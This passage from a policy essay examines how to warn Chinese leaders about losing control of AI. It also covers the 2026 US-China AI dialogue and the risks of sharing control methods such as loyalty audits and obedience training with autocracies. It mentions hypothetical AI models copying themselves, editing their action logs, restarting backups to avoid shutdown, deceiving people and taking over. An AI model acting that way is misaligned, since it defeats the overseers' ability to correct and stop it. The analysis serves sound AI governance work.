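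The dates do not support the link to China's regulations. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Musk met China's foreign minister on May 30. The Cyberspace Administration had published its draft rules on generative AI seven weeks earlier, on April 11, and it issued the final version on July 13. China already had AI rules on deepfakes, which took effect in January. If the meeting took place in early 2023, the April draft might fit Tegmark's timing, but Musk himself placed the warning in May.

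The content of the rules fits the story even less well. They dealt mainly with political content, training data and labeling. The April draft covered the research and development of generative AI, but the final version covered only services offered to the public. Fear of superintelligence would have given the officials a reason to watch laboratories more closely, but they exempted the laboratories instead. Musk may still have influenced what some leaders thought in private.

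### Other ways to describe the danger

A foreigner who wants an autocrat to take loss of control seriously has at least four alternatives to talking about his hold on power.

| Argument | What the ruler hears | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime security | An AI that nobody can stop would take power from you | It concerns what he probably cares about most | He may look for an AI loyal to him personally |
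| Shared survival | It could kill your people and ours | It explains why a foreigner is warning him | He bears the cost of restraint, while everyone shares the benefit |
| National security | It could leave your networks and power grid open to attack | His security agencies already work on such threats | It is also a reason to race |
| Economic stability | It could stop banks and ports for weeks | Officials already plan for disasters | It suits ordinary failures better than an AI that seizes power |
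| Scientific standing | Your scientists could lead the world in making AI safe | It accuses nobody | It may produce institutes and conferences but no limits |

Chinese officials and scientists already describe AI as a shared threat to survival. MIRI's collection of their statements includes a January 2025 Davos speech in which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition over AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Andrew Yao, a leader of China's AI safety institute, warned of "existential risks" and predicted that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Zeng Yi, another leader of the institute, said that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants.

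None of the statements MIRI quotes mentions a danger to the Communist Party's rule. MIRI chose them to show China's willingness to cooperate, and many come from speeches to foreigners, where a vice premier would be unlikely to discuss how his party might fall. But they are evidence against the assumption that appeals to humanity mean nothing in Beijing. In late April 2026, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined a discussion of the dangers of advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. According to Pekingnology, the discussion highlighted risks no country can manage alone. Tegmark, who popularized the regime-security argument, was also on the panel, so he works with people who prefer a different argument.

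Beijing itself likes to pair appeals to humanity with calls for access to technology. In November 2026, a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. According to China News Service, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning replied that AI is the common wealth of all humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles around it. Beijing may therefore welcome an appeal to humanity but respond by asking for access to chips.

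### A visit in April 2026

*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes six days its three American authors spent in Shanghai and Beijing shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. They spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry. None of them represented the US government. They argued that loss of control is a common risk, though each presented it differently.

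Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, drew on Western and Confucian ideas to argue for restraint and stewardship. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explained technical methods, such as several layers of monitoring and having AI help people oversee other AI. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology presented indications and warning, a method from intelligence work in which analysts decide in advance which events would probably come before a disaster and then watch for them. For loss of control, these events might include an AI copying itself without permission or editing the records of its actions.

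Kelly's method helps officials in an autocracy because they can report a fact, such as that a model edited its logs on Tuesday, without having to predict anything about the regime.

The three told their hosts that neither country could manage the risks alone, and that common cause was "not a concession" but a strategic choice. Their account never mentions the Party's hold on power. They concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they published this assessment two days before the summit ended, partly to persuade Americans that such trips are worthwhile. Their account is good evidence of how they made the argument, but it doesn't describe what any Chinese official said, so it is weak evidence of how well the argument worked.

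### How the message could backfire

Chinese officials may see a warning about loss of control as a trick to slow China down. In July 2026, when the US government was planning talks on AI, Chinese state media and commentators said that it wanted the talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times. They also predicted tighter American controls. The Commerce Department did tighten its chip restrictions in November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

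The regime-security argument is especially likely to raise this suspicion. Musk described China as willing to cooperate on AI in a conversation with Mike Gallagher, the congressman who led the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Edgerton reports that Gallagher saw the Party as more on "Team Genocidal Communism". A Chinese official who reads such remarks may wonder why any American would help the Party stay in power. The motive is obvious when the danger would kill the person warning of it too, so an American who makes the regime-security argument should add that an AI that escaped in China would not stay there.

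A ruler might also believe the warning and respond with more censorship. Chinese officials already see AI as a threat to the Party because of what chatbots might tell the public, and they have the staff and rules to deal with that. If a visitor says only that AI endangers the Party, they will probably assume he means what chatbots say. The visitor could avoid this by asking a narrower question, such as which engineers could shut down the country's most capable model within an hour, and whether they have ever tried.

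The worst outcome would be for the ruler to conclude that he needs an AI loyal to him personally. A conversation about losing power reminds him of everyone who might take it, including the people who would hold the keys to a controllable AI. Suppose he puts the yearly risk of an autonomous AI turning on him at 1 percent and the risk from key-holders at 3 percent. In the survival model described earlier, with a 1 percent risk from other people, he should choose the autonomous AI. If a warning raises his estimate of the risk from autonomous AI to 3 percent, he should switch to controllable AI. But if it also raises his estimate of the risk from key-holders to 5 percent, he should stay with autonomous AI, because he will accept a risk of up to about 4 percent from it.

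He might instead take the message as a warning about other countries' AI. That would raise $e$, his expected loss from a rival's AI escaping, but not $d$, so he would have no new reason to restrain his own laboratories. The message works as intended only if he believes that his own engineers could lose control of a system he ordered them to build, and he would not welcome hearing that from a foreigner.

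### Who should deliver it, and to whom

How much a warning should persuade an official depends partly on the speaker's motives. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that advanced AI could escape control. An American visitor would be 80 percent likely to warn him if the danger were real, and 60 percent likely even if it were not, because slowing China helps America either way. That warning should raise his estimate only to 25 percent. A Chinese scientist might also be 80 percent likely to warn him if the danger were real, but only 10 percent likely if it were not. Her warning should raise his estimate to about 67 percent. She is the better messenger, even though she may have motives of her own, such as research funding.

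Musk had exceptional access, but he acknowledged "some vested interests in China", where Tesla has a large factory. He also launched his own AI company, xAI, the same week he publicly described his warning. Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the staff of the National Security Council, and Beall used to work on AI strategy at the Pentagon. Their experience makes them credible on security, but it would be strange for either to advise the Communist Party on how to stay in power. An appeal to shared risk was probably the only argument they could make convincingly.

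Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng have led the US-China talks on AI, and they also negotiate over tariffs. Anything Bessent says about losing control of AI will therefore reach Beijing through officials whose job is to work out what he wants in return.

The right audience for a warning about loss of control depends on the regime. In an institutionalized regime, where the leader's colleagues have good reason to keep him from acquiring an AI loyal to him alone, warning a party committee or a security agency may do more good than warning the leader. In a personalist regime, colleagues cannot overrule the leader, so the warning has to reach him, preferably from someone he trusts who does not sell AI.

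Most warnings will have to pass through several officials, any of whom can drop or soften them. If four officials each have a 70 percent chance of passing a warning on intact, it has a 24 percent chance of arriving intact. If each has a 95 percent chance, it has an 81 percent chance. The wording matters because it affects how safe each official feels passing the warning on.

Chinese officials can safely repeat Xi's frequent warning that corruption could destroy the Party. But an official who announces a new threat may seem to doubt the Party's strength or to accuse the ministry that approved the AI. Human control is a safer subject because Xi talks about it himself, most prominently in his July speech, and the Party's theory journal has printed a warning that AI could threaten human survival. Officials can also raise it without making their superiors admit that the regime is in danger. For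 example, a deputy minister could write that his department needs money to test whether it can shut down its models, so that it can carry out Xi's instruction to keep AI under human control.

The regime-security argument may therefore work best if foreigners do not state it. They can explain how an AI might ignore a shutdown order and let their hosts infer the threat to their own rule.

### What the talks have produced

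The United States and China held one round of official talks on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Fudan University (2026) credits the summit with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks.

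Bessent and He discussed AI in New York on September 20. Despite its title, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade and covers AI in one sentence at the end. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on September 24 whether Beijing had agreed to an emergency hotline, the spokesman referred the question to other departments, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). The ministry confirmed the agreement two days later, after Xi's visit to Washington had ended.

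The two governments described the result in similar but not identical terms. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) summarizes the Chinese statement.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence (SI)", which it says both leaders agreed to use | Still "artificial intelligence" in its statements that autumn |
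| Dialogue | An exchange of views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Discussion of risks and benefits |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | An AI-specific dialogue in November |

Neither the United States nor China has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese model copied itself onto a provincial government's servers and engineers removed it a day later, American researchers would learn a lot from the case, but Beijing could decide it was a domestic matter. An autocrat who fears looking weak has a reason to define incidents narrowly, and so does an elected leader whose country's companies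 are selling the models.

The governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". At a press conference on September 28, a reporter suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that the mechanism looked more like the limited approach Washington favors than the broader one Beijing had promoted. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. Xinhua's Japanese service reports that he also called the talks with Washington part of building "strategic stability" between the two countries. This suggests that Beijing sees the dialogue partly as a way to manage its relationship with the United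 States.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent said on November 10 that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, and they also had to discuss trade, Taiwan and Iran. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, but it mentions no separate session on AI. AsiaOne reports that Bessent's remarks afterward were about the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Yonhap suggested in September that the "next exchange" might simply mean the leaders' own meeting, in which case the round took place but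 consisted of a few minutes of conversation. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### What framing cannot take credit for

Anthropic's Claude Mythos probably did more to start these talks than any argument. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking abilities. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that Mythos was at least partly responsible for the momentum behind AI safety before the May summit. Beijing first treated the model as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. It then worried that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom and logistics systems exposed. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, adds that Mythos sharpened fears in both capitals,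 including the fear of losing control.

According to Lee, Beijing was worried about national security and American power, not about an AI replacing the Party. This would explain why the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting incidents but not on limits. Both also wanted to calm their trade war, and AI was something else they could agree on.

The April visit cannot explain the May agreement either. While the three Americans were still in China, the Wall Street Journal reported that AI would be on the summit's agenda. The Americans may have helped Chinese researchers prepare for the talks, but the governments were already planning them.

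Similar wording is poor evidence of influence as well. Roytburg notes that Xi's September remark about keeping AI under human control almost exactly matched what speakers, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, had told the UN Security Council the day before. But an expert committee of China's science ministry had used nearly the same phrase in 2021. Someone who briefed Chinese officials in August 2026 could easily have heard Xi's remark and believed the briefing had worked.

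Historians can say why Soviet leaders accepted inspections in 1986 because they have records of Politburo meetings and the foreign minister's memoirs. No comparable sources are available for Beijing, but observers could sooner infer its leaders' motives from a policy change that the regime-security argument predicts and the other explanations do not. If China began requiring its own laboratories to prove they could shut down their most capable models, without a new foreign threat or a deal on chips, it would be reasonable to suspect that its leaders had started to fear for their own power.

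## What democracies risk by helping autocrats control AI

If an autocrat decided that he needed AI that his officials could stop, foreign governments could help by sharing tests, security standards and training methods. This would make everyone safer from an AI that escaped control in his country. But he could also use that help to make his surveillance systems and armed drones more dependable, which might make his rule harsher and more difficult to end.

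### One method, two uses

Suppose an AI flies a capital's police drones and sometimes ignores orders to land. Engineers can train it to follow instructions exactly and accept correction. It will then land when told to, but it will also follow protesters home if the police order it to, which some human officers might have refused to do.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe the AGI alignment dilemma. A very capable AI with the wrong goals might take power from people, while one that reliably does what its owners want could give them power over everyone else. Corrigible AI is a clear example, because anyone who can correct its goals can also replace them with worse ones.

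They add that the danger of misuse depends on whether an AI keeps the goals it started with or adopts its owners' new ones. An AI that only looks for tax fraud is less useful to a ruler than one that looks for whoever he currently sees as a threat. But an AI with fixed goals is harder to correct if its designers chose those goals badly.

Governments already use alignment methods for political control. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a report that China's internet regulator had companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their chatbots must refuse to answer. About half concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Western companies use similar training to stop chatbots from explaining how to build a bomb, and an engineer who knows how to do that can censor political topics by changing the list of questions.

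Beijing therefore already has the basic methods. Democracies can only decide whether to share newer ones, especially those for controlling AI agents.

### What democracies could share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. Such locks strengthen a ruler's control over his officers but don't help him control his citizens. Few AI safety methods separate these two kinds of control as clearly.

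Bucknall and colleagues compare areas of research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. They consider verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than testing and infrastructure. They do not separately consider whether a government would use what it learned against its own people. The table adds that consideration and gives judgment-based ratings for five things a democracy could share.

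| What to share | Help against loss of control | Help with repression |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | High | Low |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | High for tests of self-copying and resistance to shutdown | Low for those tests, higher for tests of hacking |
| Security against theft | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Loyalty audits | High, if they work | High |
| Training methods for obedience | High | High |

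Incident reports best balance improving safety against aiding repression. If a Chinese laboratory learns that an American model kept itself running by restarting a backup, its engineers can look for the same flaw in their own systems. The interior ministry gains little, because the report does not help it recognize faces or predict protests.

Democracies need to be more careful with tests. A ruler can use a test of whether a model copies itself to learn when to distrust the model, but not to make it more useful to the police. But tests of hacking or weapons skills may reveal military secrets. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance can make the model more capable. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks.

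Standards for protecting a model's weights would make it harder for criminals or a rebellious general to steal a dangerous system. Countries could follow the same standards without revealing their defenses. The standards would give an autocrat's surveillance systems some protection against leaks and foreign sabotage, but would not improve those systems. They also would not protect models whose weights Chinese companies have already published.

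Loyalty audits, which check an AI for hidden aims, are much harder to share safely. They could detect an AI that was planning to escape control. But doubt about an AI's loyalty is one of the few things that might stop a ruler from replacing his guards with machines. An audit he trusted would remove that doubt, and he could then replace soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd. Methods for training AI to obey would have the same effect and would also make the machines better at their work.

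Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more optimistic about robustness, which means making an AI behave reliably even when someone tries to trick it, because they see no equally direct path from it to catastrophic misuse. But people trick chatbots into answering forbidden questions, which in China include questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A more robust chatbot would censor more effectively, as Ball and Hackemann's argument implies. Democracies could still share defenses against outsiders who hijack an AI agent through instructions hidden in a web page, since those defenses do less to stop users from asking their own questions.

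A democracy also could not help Chinese companies without helping the Chinese state. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, points out that a 2017 law compels every Chinese organization to assist the intelligence services, and he is right that anyone deciding what to share should assume the security services will get it. He goes too far, though, when he describes China's AI rules as a tool of political control rather than of safety "in the Western sense", because official guidance has also proposed ways to stop an AI that escapes control.

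### How bad a lasting tyranny would be

Some people would share even the methods that help with repression, because they consider loss of control much worse than tyranny. An AI that escaped control could kill everyone, while people living under a tyrant might one day be free. Democracies also have a selfish reason to share, because their own citizens would be among the victims of an AI that escaped in China but are less exposed to Chinese repression.

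Others think a lasting tyranny could be about as bad as losing control of AI, or worse if the ruler were cruel and the AI merely indifferent to people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, warns that AI could make autocracies extremely difficult to overthrow. It could also make them crueler by replacing the people who carry out orders today, who "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be".

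Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long a tyranny would last. A regime with a 3 percent chance of ending each year has only about a 5 percent chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of lasting a century would rise to about 90 percent. How many people the regime rules matters too. A permanent tyranny over China alone would cover about a sixth of humanity, but Amodei also fears one that covers the whole world.

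A simple calculation shows how these judgments affect the decision to share. Let $x$ be the amount by which sharing a method lowers the chance of loss of control, and let $y$ be the amount by which it raises the chance of a lasting tyranny. Let $b$ be how bad the tyranny would be compared with loss of control, so that $b=1$ means they are equally bad. Sharing does more good than harm if $x>by$, or

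$$b<\frac{x}{y}$$

The figures below are invented.

| What to share | Fall in chance of loss of control ($x$) | Rise in chance of lasting tyranny ($y$) | Share if $b$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 0.5 points | 0.05 points | 10 |
| Loyalty audits | 0.5 points | 1 point | 0.5 |
| Training methods for obedience | 1 point | 3 points | 0.33 |

Someone who thinks tyranny is a fifth as bad as loss of control should share all three, while someone who thinks they are equally bad should share only the incident reports. The two can therefore cooperate on the reports without settling which disaster is worse.

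The probabilities can matter as much as how bad each disaster would be. If sharing obedience training lowered the chance of loss of control by 4 percentage points instead of 1, even someone who thought the two disasters equally bad should share it. If the autocrat's engineers would discover the method within a year anyway, both $x$ and $y$ would be smaller, and the decision would matter less.

### Whether a tyranny would prevent an AI takeover

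Someone who considers tyranny much less bad than an AI takeover might even see tyranny as protection, because a ruler who controlled the whole world could end the race to build more powerful AI. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise 20 percent, and tyranny is a tenth as bad. If an AI takeover counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm without the tyranny is 0.2, while a tyranny that removed the danger completely would do a harm of 0.1.

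But a world ruler might lose control of his AI too. If the chance of that is $r$, the expected harm under his rule is $r+0.1(1-r)$, which is more than 0.2 once $r$ exceeds about 11 percent. The risk could easily be that high. A ruler who uses AI to seize power has to trust it when most people oppose him and few will help him check it. If he took over only one country, other countries might also continue to race.

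A tyrant may also offer little protection from AI, because an AI that helps him take power and then keeps obeying him was probably fairly easy to control anyway. The chance of an AI takeover without him might have been only 5 percent, and his rule would then be worse than that risk, even if he removed it entirely. The case for accepting a tyranny is therefore weak even for people who fear AI much more than they fear tyrants.

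### AI that obeys the law

Some legal scholars would rather build AI that is loyal to its owner only within the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) contrast such systems with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this serves their owner and they expect to get away with it. The scholars give priority to the core of constitutional and criminal law, especially where AI does the work of government officials, and do not want AI to follow every minor rule. A government might have to show that an AI follows the law before using it for such work.

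This proposal is much more attractive in a democracy than in an autocracy. *Law-Following AI* appeals to the legitimacy of laws that a democratic society has enacted. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly describes legal rules as products of legitimate institutions "at least in democratic societies governed by the rule of law". An AI that followed Chinese law would help prosecute people for inciting subversion of state power.

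An autocrat can also change the law. A law-following AI would have enforced China's limit of two presidential terms until March 2018, when the legislature abolished it, and would then have accepted a third term. Democracies could not share the training method and still keep the ruler from choosing which rules the AI follows, because engineers who can train an AI to follow a constitution can train it to follow a decree.

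Law-following AI might still protect the ruling group in an institutionalized regime, because the leader would have to change the party's written rules openly before using the army's AI against his colleagues. Citizens would gain much less, because the party would still write the rules.

Controllable AI could also make treaties more credible. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that a state will hesitate to make an agreement if the other side cannot show that its AI agents will comply. An autocrat who cannot control his AI agents may break a treaty he meant to keep. Democracies therefore have a reason to want his AI to follow any treaty he signs, even if they object to most of his laws.

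### Building a lead first

Amodei would put more effort into keeping autocracies behind than into helping them. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest danger among those who might use AI to seize power, and opposes selling it chips, chip-making tools or data centers. He wants democracies to become strong enough in AI to defend themselves and to contain autocracies' abuses. He thinks democracies should set limits on their own governments and then promote an international taboo against the worst uses of AI.

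He says he is skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, but makes a possible exception for biological weapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". The same reasoning supports sharing incident reports, since dictators do not want to lose control of AI either. A country can share them and still refuse to sell chips, so his position is more compatible with limited sharing than it first appears.

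Other parts of his plan would make cooperation harder. He wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A ruler who reads this may suspect that a shared safety tool contains a backdoor, much as Saddam Hussein suspected that weapons inspectors were working with plotters. Developing shared tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest for verification, would ease this suspicion but probably not end it.

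The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir. These interests justify examining Amodei's argument closely, but they do not make it wrong. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects to his framing of the danger in national terms. A race for the lead could leave both sides less time for safety. A lead makes loss of control less likely only if the leading country uses it to slow down.

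### The same tools in elected hands

Democracies that withheld every control method from autocrats would still have those methods at home. Amodei ranks democracies competitive in AI as the second most serious danger, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the usual safeguards. He worries that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

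In a 2024 dissent, US Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering a Navy SEAL team to assassinate a political rival. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. Lawfare points out that AI agents have no innate fear of punishment. An elected leader who had such agents could give the same order without needing anyone willing to risk prison.

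Political leaders and company owners already try to change what AI models say. Ball and Hackemann report that the Trump administration has pressed companies to align their models with its agenda, for example by removing instructions about diversity. They also report that Elon Musk had his company's chatbot, Grok, altered after he disagreed with its answers. Changing a chatbot's answers is far less dangerous than commanding an army, but both are easier when one person can change a model without anyone else's approval.

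According to *The Dictatorship Eval*, a leader's ability to alter a model at will would not show up in any test based on talking to the public version, so someone also has to check who can change the model and whether those changes leave a record. A democracy could give this job to its courts and legislature as well as its executive, and require several people to approve any change to an AI that controls weapons.

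Democracies could safely publish the design of such a system, because the system would make an AI harder for one person to misuse. A personalist ruler would have no interest in it, but a party committee that feared its own leader might adopt it.
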